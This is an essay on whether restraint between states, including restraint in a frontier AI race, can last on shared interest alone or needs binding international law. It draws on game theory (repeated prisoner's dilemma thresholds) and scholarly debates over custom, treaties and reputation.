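# Can international restraint, including restraint in the AI race, last on shared interest alone, or does it need binding law?

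## What restraint, self-enforcement and legal obligation mean between states

States practise international restraint when they hold back from things they are able to do, such as testing nuclear weapons or racing to build more powerful AI. A restraint norm is a shared expectation among states that none of them will take such a step. Some restraint norms rest on treaties, some on unwritten law, and others only on a shared interest in restraint. Lawyers, economists and political scientists disagree about how much the legal form matters, and most of all about what happens to a norm when the interests behind it change.

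Suppose two rival states both hold back on frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time) because each fears an accident. A year later, one government fears an accident less, perhaps because its engineers have found better safety methods or a new cabinet doubts the danger. What, if anything, keeps it restrained? Such a change is plausible. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other policy fields.

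### Promises without an enforcer

Within a country, two firms that sign a contract can count on a court to enforce it. States have no court of general mandatory jurisdiction above them and no publicly appointed "policeman", as Norman and Trachtman note in *The Customary International Law Game* (2005). Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a ruler. But *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) points out that even the extreme cases have rules, most notably those that define sovereignty.

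Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, list three consequences for a state that breaks an agreement: its reputation suffers, which makes later agreements harder to get; the injured state may retaliate; and the injured state may stop keeping its own side of the bargain. They doubt that these consequences deter enough. Retaliation also hurts the state that retaliates, and in an agreement among many states, each would rather leave it to someone else. Reputation works poorly because outsiders often cannot see what happened or tell who was at fault. Yet Finke thinks the loss of reputation would be a great power's main reason to comply with an AI agreement, unless each state had a technical means of halting the other's AI development, as some proposals would provide.

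Much therefore depends on whether an arrangement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by complying than by breaking away, given what the others do, with no outside enforcer. A treaty can be self-enforcing, and so can a handshake agreement or a habit that nobody has ever discussed. A norm can stop being self-enforcing overnight, without anyone having broken a promise, because self-enforcement depends entirely on what the parties want and expect.

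### What makes a rule binding

A rule is legally binding when it creates an obligation under international law, whether or not anyone can enforce it. States make binding rules mainly by treaty and custom.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the document is called. A state can consent to be bound by signing, by ratifying, or by any other means the parties agree on. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, or "promises must be kept". A party cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. Even before ratifying, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

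Custom, or customary international law, is unwritten law formed by general state practice that states accept as legally required. Lawyers call that acceptance *opinio juris*, and without it even a regular practice is only a habit. Norman and Trachtman point out that even the duty to keep treaties is customary, so all treaty law depends on state practice and acceptance, not on a legislature. They call custom "something of a feat of levitation" but go on to defend it.

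A state that changes its mind about a treaty is still legally bound by it. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a party may leave a treaty because of an unforeseen change of circumstances only if those circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms the obligations it still has to perform. A government that has only come to fear accidents less would find this hard to show, because its obligations would be the same as before. Finke suggests that a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members would be more likely to qualify. However, many treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice, so a legally binding commitment may not last.

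A state can clearly breach a binding treaty without any court having the power to rule on it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, hears a case only if the states involved have consented. They can accept its jurisdiction in general, for one dispute, or through a clause in a treaty, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *International Court of Justice (ICJ)* entry. A president of the Court said in a speech published by the Council of Europe that roughly 15% of contentious cases rest on a special agreement about one existing dispute. Once a state has consented, the Court's decision binds it.

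Many agreements between states are exchanges of promises that the parties do not intend to be law. Scholars call these non-binding agreements, or soft law. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is drafting guidance on how to tell them from treaties. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the drafting committee's definition: a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. Whether an agreement meets this definition depends on the participants' intention. A clause that disclaims legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not intend to be legally bound, though perhaps not where other provisions contradict it. An agreement's name does little to determine its status, and a "memorandum of understanding" may turn out to be a treaty.

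Scholars differ on whether bindingness comes in degrees. Guzman and Meyer place soft law on a spectrum from full treaties to mere political positions, and Abbott and colleagues also treat obligation as a matter of degree. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) treats an agreement as either legally binding or not, even though its other features can vary by degree. This binary distinction seems more useful for asking whether law restrains states. The definition of "binding" should also exclude effectiveness, as it does for Abbott and colleagues. If "binding" meant "effective", binding rules would restrain states by definition, leaving nothing to investigate.

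### Bindingness, verification and punishment

In debate, people who call an agreement "binding" tend to assume also that others can check whether a state complies and that a breach will bring a penalty. Raustiala separates an agreement's legal status from its provisions for monitoring and for dealing with breaches. An agreement can have any one of the three without the others.

Law can exist without verification. The Genocide Convention binds its parties but, as Guzman and Meyer note, provides for no formal monitoring system. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but Abbott and colleagues find that it gave third parties almost no legal authority to interpret or apply it.

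States can punish each other for breaking limits that are not legally binding. Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic arms, in 1979, but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1982 the Reagan administration told Moscow that it would not pursue ratification either. Reagan still said the United States would observe the limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and Guzman and Meyer recount that both sides did so for several years. In their reading, the 1982 statement had ended any hard legal obligation. Even so, a side that broke the limits stood to lose the other's restraint.

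States can verify restraint even when there is no legal obligation or agreed penalty behind it. If a government suspends underground nuclear tests but reserves the right to resume at any time, its neighbours' seismographs will still register the next explosion. Institutions can also oversee commitments that are not legally binding. The states that adopted Agenda 21, a long programme on environment and development, at Rio in 1992 clearly intended it to be non-binding, but they still left rather weak UN agencies to carry it out.

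These distinctions matter when someone cites a failed treaty as proof that law is weak, or a durable informal deal as proof that law is unnecessary. The treaty may have failed because it had no inspectors, and the informal deal may have lasted because each side could watch the other. States also choose the form of their promises, which makes binding and non-binding promises hard to compare. Guzman and Meyer share the common view that, all else equal, a non-binding promise changes behaviour less than a binding one. But a state may be willing to promise more when the promise is not law, so all else is seldom equal.

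### Four situations and the motive to cheat

Whether a norm is self-enforcing depends on what each side wants and what it expects the other to do. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have names for the main possibilities.

In a coincidence of interest, each state would behave the same way whatever the others did, just as two neighbours might each mend their own roof before winter. The 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia on strategic nuclear weapons seems to come close. A White House fact sheet that Raustiala quotes described it as codifying deep reductions that Presidents Bush and Putin had already announced. No state in such a situation has a motive to cheat, but the agreement does little to change behaviour, and the restraint lasts only as long as the states' interest in it.

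In a coordination game, states gain by matching each other and, once matched, have no reason to deviate. Examples include drivers keeping to the same side of the road and states using a common technical standard. States may well argue over which standard to adopt. They need a focal point, a solution each state picks because it expects the others to pick it too. Guzman and Meyer hold that in simple cases any method of designating a focal point will produce compliance. A non-binding text will often be enough, and it may be less work for officials than a treaty.

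In an assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome but will race if it expects the other to race. Depositors in a sound bank would all rather leave their money in, but each will rush to withdraw it if they hear that the others are about to. Two states in a border crisis may both prefer to keep their armies in barracks but mobilise anyway because each fears that the other will do so first. Neither side in such a game gains by cheating a partner who complies, so the danger comes from doubt about what the partner will do.

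In the harsher prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing, or by breaking some other rule, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Two petrol stations on the same road can agree to keep prices high, but each then profits by undercutting the other. States that share a fishing ground have a similar incentive, because each fleet gains from a larger catch while the stock declines for all. Norman and Trachtman explain that if states play this game once, or a fixed number of times known in advance, the theory predicts that they will all cheat. They add that in shared-resource problems the temptation to cheat can grow as more states comply, because there is more left to take. The prediction can change if states deal with each other repeatedly with no fixed end.

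Of these situations, only the prisoner's dilemma gives a state a standing motive to cheat a partner that keeps its word. But states can move from one situation to another. Suppose two AI rivals both start out holding back, either because each fears its own systems enough to do so alone (a coincidence of interest) or because each will do so if the other does (an assurance game). If one government then comes to care less about an accident and more about the lead, racing may look better to it whatever its rival does. That change alone can end restraint on both sides if the other government, though as frightened as before, would rather race than be the only one holding back.

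### What states could hold back from in AI

Restraint in frontier AI could take several forms. Finke discusses a cap on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a system. Even under a cap below what developers commonly use today, they could keep improving their systems with better data and algorithms, and states could raise the cap in steps until it no longer constrained anyone. A pause would go further and stop the training of more capable systems for a time. States could also leave development alone and require developers to test each system for dangerous abilities before release. Inspectors would have very different work under each of these forms. Large training runs need chips and data centres, and the fastest frontier data centre that Finke cites took around four months to build. A safety test leaves much less to observe from outside, and its result is only as reliable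 as the test itself and the developer's honesty in running it.

### Four answers

The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue in *The Limits of International Law* (2005) that states restrain themselves only while it serves their interests, and that custom has no force of its own. In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* (2021), they judge that this sceptical approach has "aged well". On one view from game theory, states that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain restraint without law, even when tempted to cheat, because cheating would lose them the other's future cooperation. Defenders of custom maintain that steady practice can become binding once states accept it as law. Norman and Trachtman argue that this acceptance strengthens the incentive to comply by linking the rule to the rest of the legal system. Those who want a binding treaty answer that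 a formal promise gives states more to lose by breaking away when their interests change, because rational states, as Guzman argues in *The Promise of International Law*, value a reputation for keeping their legal obligations.

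## The view that states restrain themselves only while it pays

In *The Limits of International Law*, Goldsmith and Posner (2005) argue that states' interests alone explain why states have behaved alike for long periods. Lawyers have tended to explain such behavior by a sense of legal duty. The book's first chapter is a revised version of a 1999 article, *A Theory of Customary International Law*, in which Goldsmith and Posner first set out the theory.

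The theory assumes that a state acts as a single agent and that its interest is whatever its leaders prefer. Posner and Goldsmith recall that they allowed these preferences to include almost anything except a wish to comply with international law for its own sake. They did not deny that leaders have such a wish, but they wanted to see how much they could explain without it.

### Four causes of one pattern

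Suppose the navies of two neighbouring countries have left each other's fishing boats alone for fifty years. The theory allows four causes.

The simplest explanation for restraint between states is a coincidence of interest. For example, two navies may leave each other's boats alone because a captured boat is worth less than the fuel a warship burns to catch it. Neither would seize boats even if the other started to.

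Coercion requires a strong country and a weak one. For example, the weak country might want to seize boats but hold back because the strong one has threatened to shell its harbour if it does. The strong country leaves the weak one's boats alone only because it has no use for them.

In bilateral cooperation, each navy would profit from seizing one of the other side's boats, but holds back because the other would retaliate with years of captures. According to *The Promise of International Law*, Guzman's book relies mostly on this model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model requires that dealings have no fixed end, that states care enough about the future, and that they gain more from continued cooperation than from cheating once. Guzman's example is the 1909 treaty on the waters that the United States shares with Canada. Either country could divert a river before it crosses the border,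 but each gains more from the arrangement than from one diversion that ends the other's compliance.

The remaining cause is bilateral coordination. Each navy wants to keep foreign boats out of its own waters and avoid an accidental clash, but neither cares much exactly where the boundary runs. Once both patrol up to the same line, neither gains by choosing another.

An observer would see the same fifty quiet years in all four cases, and a lawyer might call them custom. On this theory the label has no effect, because whether the quiet lasts depends only on the payoffs. Different changes could end it in each case. A rise in the price of fish could end a coincidence of interest, and a new navy in the weak country could end coercion. Cooperation could collapse if one government stopped caring about next season. Coordination is more stable, but even that might fail if someone found oil under the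 line.

### Enemy cargo and foreign ambassadors

The book tests the theory on four customary rules, among them neutrality at sea, diplomatic immunity and the old three-mile limit on territorial waters.

Under the neutrality rule called "free ships, free goods", a country at war may not take enemy property from a neutral ship unless the goods are contraband, meaning supplies useful for war. The main European powers adopted the rule in 1856. The United States did not join them, but during its Civil War the Union announced that it would respect enemy goods on neutral ships.

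On this view, the Union left Southern goods on British ships partly because of a coincidence of interest and partly in response to coercion, although its restraint looks like obedience to custom. It was already blockading Southern ports, so it had little to gain from seizing the goods at sea as well, and it had good reason not to provoke Britain, which had the world's strongest navy. Where the Union had more to gain, it stretched the law. Its courts condemned British cargoes bound for neutral ports such as Nassau, on the ground that their real destination was the Confederacy. In 1915 Britain itself set out to stop all seaborne trade with Germany, including goods on neutral ships, as one would expect on this view in a war of that size.

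The legal scholar David Golove, whom Guzman quotes in *The Promise of International Law*, called the account of the Civil War "cherry-picked". He objects that it relies on motives inferred from events and neglects abundant direct evidence of what the decision-makers were thinking. In his reading, custom played a surprisingly robust part in the long disputes between the United States and Britain over neutral rights. Another international lawyer, Detlev Vagts, had already disputed an earlier version of the case studies in 2004. If Golove is right about even one dispute, the claim that custom never has an influence of its own is false.

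The *Trent* affair of 1861 suggests why it is hard to settle whether states restrain themselves only while it pays. A Union warship stopped a British mail steamer and took off two Confederate envoys. Britain demanded their release and sent troops to Canada, and the Union gave the envoys up. The Union may have yielded because of the troops. But Britain saw the seizure as a breach of neutral rights, and it might not have threatened war over an act it thought lawful. If so, the Union yielded to a threat that the law had helped to produce.

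Goldsmith and Posner answered their critics in a 2006 essay. In its abstract, reproduced on the international law blog Opinio Juris in *Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner Respond* (2006), they complain that most critics attacked the book's methodology and not its "distinctive empirical claims". Golove's objection, however, does address those claims. Goldsmith and Posner also concede that the large body of statistical work since 2005 has studied particular treaties and regimes without testing general theories of international law. The evidence for their theory's claims about custom therefore still comes largely from cases they selected.

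Diplomatic immunity fits this view better. A host government does not prosecute an ambassador, even for a serious crime, and can at most expel the offender. The temptation to do more can be strong. In 1984 someone inside the Libyan embassy in London shot dead a police officer in the street outside. Britain, which had diplomats of its own in Tripoli, let the people in the building go home. On this view, immunity is bilateral cooperation, in which each government protects the other's envoys because its own are within the other's reach. This protection should weaken when a government sets little value on the relationship. Revolutionary Iran backed the militants who seized the American embassy in 1979, and it kept holding the hostages after the International Court of Justice ordered their release.

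Britain's conduct in 1984 fits both views, since a believer in legal duty would also have predicted it. Iran's conduct is better evidence for the self-interest view, because Iran broke the rule even though it was as bound by it as any other state.

### Restraint among many states

Nearly every state respects diplomatic immunity. Posner and Goldsmith would explain this by looking at many separate pairs of states, each with its own reasons to comply, rather than at one worldwide norm. They regard genuine cooperation among many states as fragile, and *The Promise of International Law* quotes the passage in their book that explains why. In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, every state would have to punish every violator, as well as every state that failed to punish one, and so on. In practice, the victim nearly always has to act alone.

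Guzman replies that this argument covers only outright punishment and leaves out damage to a state's reputation and the possibility that other states will stop complying in return. For example, World Trade Organization (WTO) members may withdraw trade concessions when another member raises tariffs under a safeguard clause without compensating them. Guzman also cites trade rules that bar members from discriminating among one another, and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, which led to a sharp fall in the use of one class of them.

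Fifteen years later Posner and Goldsmith could answer that the United States under Trump had disabled the WTO's appeals body and started a trade war. Both sides can find support in that history, because the trade rules worked among many states for decades but weakened once a very powerful member decided that they no longer served its interests.

### What legal form adds

Posner and Goldsmith think international law can be stable, because states that have begun to cooperate usually do best by continuing. But they doubt that a norm outlives a change in interests or relative power. When either changes, they expect states to break the rule, or to foresee the breach and renegotiate. On this view, shared interest is no reason to expect restraint to last, because the interest may change, and law adds little assurance.

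Non-binding promises can also set the terms of a self-enforcing deal, and the two authors count the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran among the prominent recent examples. They suggest that states may still sign treaties because a treaty can add three things. A ratification vote shows other states how much domestic support the agreement has, standard rules of interpretation apply, and governments by convention treat a treaty as the more serious promise. A clear text also makes it harder for a state to deny that it cheated. These features can make a treaty sturdier than a custom or an informal agreement, even if the legal duty itself adds nothing.

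Guzman argues in *The Promise of International Law* that if governments only wanted to show how serious a promise was, they could print their gravest promises on red paper and lesser ones on yellow or green, which would be far less trouble than ratifying a treaty. He argues that they use treaties because all states accept the customary rule that treaties must be kept, and breaking one shows a willingness to ignore that rule. If he is right, custom does influence behaviour. Goldsmith and Posner could reply that a treaty may be credible because getting it through the legislature takes a government months of effort, whereas printing a promise on red paper takes almost none.

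### The charge of circularity

Guzman shares the two authors' methods but objects that they assumed their main result. They excluded any preference for complying with law from their assumptions, so they could not then show that states have no such preference. Yet they end the book by saying they have argued that self-interest, rather than habit or moral pull, best explains compliance.

Posner and Goldsmith reply that they excluded a preference for complying as a matter of method. In their book, they call it "unenlightening" to say that states comply because they prefer to, since this doesn't help predict when they will. That is a fair defence of the method, and a theory that leaves the preference out may still explain a good deal of what states do. But leaving it out gives no grounds for the stronger conclusion that it makes no difference.

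A related worry is that the theory could fit any evidence. Hockett (2006), in *The Limits of Their World*, a hostile review of the book, points out that a theory no conceivable evidence could disprove is uninformative about the world. Models of rational choice avoid this problem only if they specify what the agents want in a way that others can check. If a historian infers from the Union's restraint that restraint must have served its interests, one of the four causes will always be available to explain it. A proper test would establish a state's interests from other evidence, such as cabinet papers, and then look for cases in which those interests changed but the state's conduct stayed the same. Golove calls for roughly this kind of test when he appeals to the archives.

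The theory may also be wrong to treat law and interest as opposed. *Translation of Common Sense*, a response to Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Erik Voeten's later work on custom, notes that a customary rule may constrain states in the short term while reflecting their long-term interest. Goldsmith and Posner could accept much of this, because in their own account of bilateral cooperation states also accept short-term constraints for long-term gain. They would still deny that a rule's legal status adds anything to the restraint.

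### Whether law can constrain a selfish state

In *The Promise of International Law*, Guzman argues that binding law adds to restraint even when a state cares only about itself, because the state has an interest in its reputation for keeping its legal obligations.

For example, suppose a state would gain 100 by breaking a rule and lose 98 in cooperation, so it breaks the rule. If the rule is also law, and breaking the law would lose the state another 5 in reputation, the total loss is 103 and the state complies. If the gain were 150, the extra 5 would make no difference. Guzman argues that custom would never matter only if no state ever faced a decision as close as the one with a gain of 100, which would be surprising.

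Goldsmith and Posner are wary of arguments from reputation. They argue that a state can have a good name in trade and a bad one on the environment, that it may care about other kinds of reputation, and that changing circumstances often make treaties obsolete. Guzman answers that a good name in trade is still worth protecting, and that states sign treaties partly to guard against later changes by settling in advance who bears the risk. But Guzman agrees that customary international law probably has little effect on reputation, and in 2006 knew of no strong evidence either way on the influence of customary law.

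So the two sides differ mainly about decisions where the gains and losses from breaking a rule are nearly equal. In Guzman's model, too, a state may break a rule when the gain is very large. A government that expected more powerful AI to give it a decisive lead would probably have reason to break the rule, unless it stood to lose just as much in other ways.

They also disagree about what legal talk reveals. If law doesn't influence governments, it is odd that they spend so much effort arguing about it. The book argues that a state gives up almost nothing by talking this way, while staying silent would mark it as uncooperative. Every state therefore does it, and nobody can tell from the talk who will comply. Guzman objects that lawsuits, monitoring and treaty negotiations are expensive, and that the book never explains why a state would want to seem cooperative if reputation counts for so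 little. His objection is stronger for a treaty that took years to negotiate than for a joint statement at a summit. If two AI powers merely declared that they favoured caution, the book's account would seem to fit better.

### A safety breakthrough in one country

Suppose again that two AI powers are in a coincidence of interest, where each has stopped training more capable systems only because it fears losing control of its own. Then engineers in one country find a method that convinces their government it can control much stronger systems.

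On this view, that government resumes training as soon as it trusts the method. It has made no promise, and its rival's restraint gives it no reason to wait. A treaty would probably not prevent this, though it might affect how the government goes about it. The government could ask for new terms before the first big training run, give notice of withdrawal, or interpret the text to permit what it wants to do.

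The other government keeps holding back alone if it fears its own systems more than falling behind. It may try to coerce its rival, for instance by threatening sanctions or cutting off supplies that data centres need, but this would work only if it could hurt the rival by more than the rival expected to gain. The country with the breakthrough might share its safety method, perhaps because an accident abroad could harm it too. Sharing the method would make an accident less likely, but it would also remove the other side's only reason for restraint.

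Both might then race, and later find that they would be better off if neither did. Under the theory, two states in that position can cooperate if each can respond to a breach and expects to keep dealing with the other. But they would have to build that cooperation from the beginning. Each had held back because it feared its own machines, so neither would have learned whether the other keeps a promise when doing so is against its interest.

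## The view that repeated dealings can hold restraint without law

Goldsmith and Posner expect a restraint norm to fail once the interests behind it change. Game theorists can calculate how large that change would have to be. In their models, two states that expect to keep dealing with each other can hold back without law, and may continue to do so even after breaking away becomes more tempting.

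### Knowing where the line is

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea of a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These choices were no better than others in themselves, but each person expected the other to think of them. Schelling applied the idea to war. Two armies can both recognise a rule of no poison gas without discussing it, but a rule of only a little gas would leave them guessing how much, where and against whom. Two AI powers might likewise find it easier to keep to a ban on training runs above some round number of operations than to a vague promise of caution.

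The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work in *Convention* (1969). In Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. The reverse would have worked as well, but if both rang they got a busy signal, and if both waited the call didn't resume. For Lewis, a habit like this is a convention when people conform to it, expect others to conform, and prefer to conform as long as the others do. They don't have to agree on it aloud, because they can tell from past practice what to expect.

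A convention can survive considerable change in people's interests. An Oberlin caller who had grown tired of calling back after being cut off would still do it, because otherwise the conversation would be over. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, each side gains by exceeding the limit even when both know exactly what it is.

### A future worth protecting

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied how cooperation survives that temptation in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. A simple program called tit for tat won, and it won again in a larger second tournament. The program cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod concluded that cooperation can benefit even selfish players if they are likely enough to meet again.

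He found a human example on the Western Front in the First World War. In quiet sectors, units that faced each other for weeks often avoided shooting to kill, and some shelled the same empty spot at the same hour each day. They did this without a legal agreement and against their commanders' wishes. Each side held back because the other could retaliate later. The practice broke down when headquarters began to order raids, which soldiers could not fake the way they had faked shelling.

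The condition for such restraint takes only a few lines to derive. In each round, a state gets R if both sides hold back and P if both race. A state that breaks first gets T for that round, while its partner gets S. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the largest, followed by R, P and S. The discount factor, δ, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a state values the next round compared with the present one. If δ is 0.5, a benefit of 6 is worth 3 when it comes one round later and 1.5 when it comes two rounds later.

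Suppose that a single breach ends cooperation for good, a response that game theorists call grim trigger. A state that always complies gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

A state that breaks gets T once and P in every round after that, which is worth

T + δP/(1−δ).

Complying is at least as good as breaking if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1−δ gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

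δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

Norman and Trachtman derive the same condition, in other letters, for each state in a group of any size.

If R is 6, P is 2 and T is 8, the threshold is 2/6, or 0.33. A state with a δ of 0.5 complies, because restraint is worth 12 to it and breaking is worth 10. If T rises to 11, perhaps because faster chips would turn a few months' head start into a larger lead, the threshold rises to 5/9, or 0.56. Restraint is still worth 12, but breaking is now worth 13, so the same state breaks.

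A self-enforcing norm can therefore survive some change in incentives. In this example, the gain from breaking the norm first could rise from 8 to 10 without giving the state a reason to break it. Downs and Jones (2002) make the same point in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, arguing that a small rise in the burden of complying will end only relationships that yield little.

Two changes can together break a norm that would survive either one alone. For instance, a new safety method might make a mutual race less frightening, which raises P, and also let a government exploit a lead faster, which raises T.

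| Change in interests (R stays at 6) | T | P | Threshold | Value of breaking | State with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 0.33 | 10 | complies |
| Much larger gain from breaking first | 11 | 2 | 0.56 | 13 | breaks |
| Slightly larger gain from breaking first | 9 | 2 | 0.43 | 11 | complies |
| Mutual race less costly | 8 | 3.5 | 0.44 | 11.5 | complies |
| Both of the smaller changes | 9 | 3.5 | 0.55 | 12.5 | breaks |

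The discount factor, δ, can change too. Norman and Trachtman calculate it by multiplying a state's patience by the probability that its dealings with the other side will continue. A government that values next year at nine-tenths of this year, but sees only a 50% chance that the arrangement will still matter by then, has a δ of 0.45. A government that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage might put that chance lower. *Precedent and Custom*, a response to Verdier and Voeten's theory of custom, raises the related question of what happens to customary rules in one-off situations, where long-term interests matter little.

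Nobody has good measurements of these payoffs. Norman and Trachtman admit they must rely on subjective judgement when they fit real cases to the model. A government can use the formula to see which changes endanger a norm, but not yet to predict whether a particular norm would survive them.

### Punishments that states would carry out

Grim trigger relies on a threat to punish for ever, which is hard to believe. Downs and Jones imagine a group of oil producers who agree to limit output and to abandon the agreement permanently if anyone cheats. One country overproduces to pay for putting down a rebellion, and the others raise their output in response. After some years the cheating country's president points out that everyone is losing money and proposes that they start again. The others have every reason to accept, and if the cheat foresees this, the threat doesn't deter it. Downs and Jones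 know of few if any cases in which states have abandoned a treaty over a violation and refused ever to make a similar one.

Norman and Trachtman think grim trigger may be more common than it looks. When one state departs from a custom that is still forming, the others may abandon the custom for good, leaving no rule to show that this happened. For rules that do exist, they offer a milder strategy called penance. After a breach, the violator must comply for one round while the injured state does not, and then both comply again. They see something like penance in the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which let an injured state respond only in proportion to the injury, and only to make the violator stop and repair the damage. They reject tit for tat, despite its success in Axelrod's tournaments, because after one breach the two sides would take turns breaking the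 rule forever.

With a more believable punishment, restraint may fail at a lower T. Under penance the threshold becomes (T−R)/(R−S). If S is 0 in the example above, the threshold is still 0.33 when T is 8, but it rises to 0.83 when T is 11. The state with a δ of 0.5 abandons restraint once T passes 9, rather than 10 as under grim trigger.

Weak penalties may also be deliberate. Downs and Jones argue that states know compliance will be harder at some times than at others, and so prefer agreements that they can occasionally break if they accept a penalty. They note that many governments did not want strict enforcement of the postwar trade rules because they expected to need temporary tariffs when unemployment rose. A norm that works this way can survive some breaches, which is reassuring in trade but would be less so where a single breach could do lasting harm.

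### From two states to many

Goldsmith and Posner doubt that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation among many states, because it would need an endless chain of punishments. Norman and Trachtman avoid this chain by assuming that only the injured state retaliates, and only against the violator. If other states also retaliate, compliance is even easier to sustain.

In their model, whether states keep a customary rule depends on eight things. Four of them matter even between two states: the value of cooperating compared with cheating, the states' patience, how long they expect their dealings to last, and how often they deal with each other. Frequency matters because a state that cheats gains for only a month if its partner can respond within a month. A yearly δ of 0.5 equals a monthly δ of about 0.94, far above either grim-trigger threshold in the example.

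The number of states also matters, although Norman and Trachtman count only those effectively involved. They quote the lawyer Oscar Schachter's observation that perhaps three or four naval powers made most of the law of the sea. A rule on frontier AI might likewise depend on a handful of states. The least patient member limits how much restraint a group can sustain, so patient states may do better to leave an impatient one out, though this helps little if that state is the rival they are worried about.

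Extra members can make a rule harder or easier to keep, depending on what it protects. In a fishery, a state gains more by cheating as more states comply, so the threshold for keeping the rule rises with each new member. With a common technical standard, the effect can be the opposite, because a state that doesn't use the standard loses more as the group grows. Norman and Trachtman see this second pattern in the rule on suing foreign governments. Until 1952 the United States let foreign states claim immunity from its courts even over commercial acts. It then joined the states that allowed such suits, and so exposed itself to them abroad. As more states did the same, traders had less need to check which governments they could sue.

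Information is another of the eight. The model assumes that states can see every breach, which is reasonable for an arrested ambassador but much less so for pollution at sea. Where states cannot see a breach for themselves, courts or private watchdogs may help establish who cheated.

The last item is the states' other dealings with each other. Norman and Trachtman argue that a state can use "slack enforcement power" from one rule to support another. In the arrangement above where T is 11, a state with a δ of 0.5 gets 13 from breaking and 12 from complying. Suppose the same two states also have a trade deal in which breaking is worth 10 and complying 12. If a breach of either ends both, breaking both is worth 23 and keeping both is worth 24, so the trade deal sustains an arrangement that would have failed alone.

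Downs and Jones doubt that states often connect their dealings in this way. The United States sometimes threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over human rights, but it did not also threaten to oppose China's participation in environmental or arms agreements. Norman and Trachtman answer that states that sign a treaty may be agreeing to use only the remedies it provides, whereas a state injured by a breach of customary international law has no such limit on its response.

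A great power may also have little to fear from the states it injures. If it loses almost nothing from mutual non-compliance, so that P is 5.5 instead of 2, the threshold in the original example rises from 0.33 to 0.8. Norman and Trachtman suggest that an independent arbiter could help by organising a joint response. They offer no statistics on any of this, and their case studies only illustrate the argument. They have shown that custom could restrain many selfish states under plausible conditions, which is enough to answer the claim that it could not.

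### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

Guzman's book *How International Law Works* (2008) is, as Thompson notes, based on the same three consequences of a breach that Guzman and Meyer list. Guzman calls them reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Reciprocity means that the other side stops complying, which is the fall from R to P in the formula. The formula leaves out the further losses from retaliation and reputation. When T is 11, the state in the example gains only 1 from a breach, so sanctions or lost deals worth more than that would keep it complying.

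Reciprocity works only if the injured state can direct its response at the violator, a condition Verdier and Voeten accept in their *Response to Professors Meyer, Ohlin and Lorite Escorihuela*. A country can close its ports to one neighbour's ships, but if it retaliates against a polluter by polluting the ocean, it harms other states too.

Reputation has drawn the most argument. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, treats it as other states' belief about how much a state will give up to keep its word. They might expect a state with a good reputation to give up as much as 10 units to keep a promise, and one with a bad reputation only 4. They revise these beliefs when a state surprises them. Breaking a promise that would take 15 units to keep would not change either state's reputation, because everyone would expect the breach. Similarly, Iceland would earn no credit for keeping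 a promise not to invade Lesotho, because it would not have invaded anyway.

The model implies that the reputational penalty for breaking a norm can be weakest when a state is most tempted to break it. If everyone can see that a state's interests have shifted a long way, other states will expect a breach and think no worse of the state afterwards.

Downs and Jones argue that a breach usually harms a state's reputation only in similar agreements. They give the example of a householder whose young neighbour botches a website. If the neighbour is a stranger, the householder may trust him with nothing else, but if he has done odd jobs reliably for years, the householder merely concludes that he is bad at programming and still leaves him the house keys. States also have long records with each other, so they will lower their opinion of a violator only for agreements that could become harder to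 keep for similar reasons and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. Even if a state's reputations are still worth protecting, as Guzman told Goldsmith and Posner, it has less to lose from any one breach than if all its agreements were at stake.

Brewster (2009) argues in *The limits of reputation on compliance* that a breach in one field can even make a state look more reliable in another. If voters elect a Green party, other states may expect the new government to break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules but to keep its environmental treaties more faithfully. Brewster also points out that governments, not states, decide whether to comply. A government with two years left in office has little reason to consider the harm to its successors' reputation, and those successors may be able to repair it easily if foreigners blame the previous government. A change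 of government may therefore weaken restraint even when the country's interests have stayed the same.

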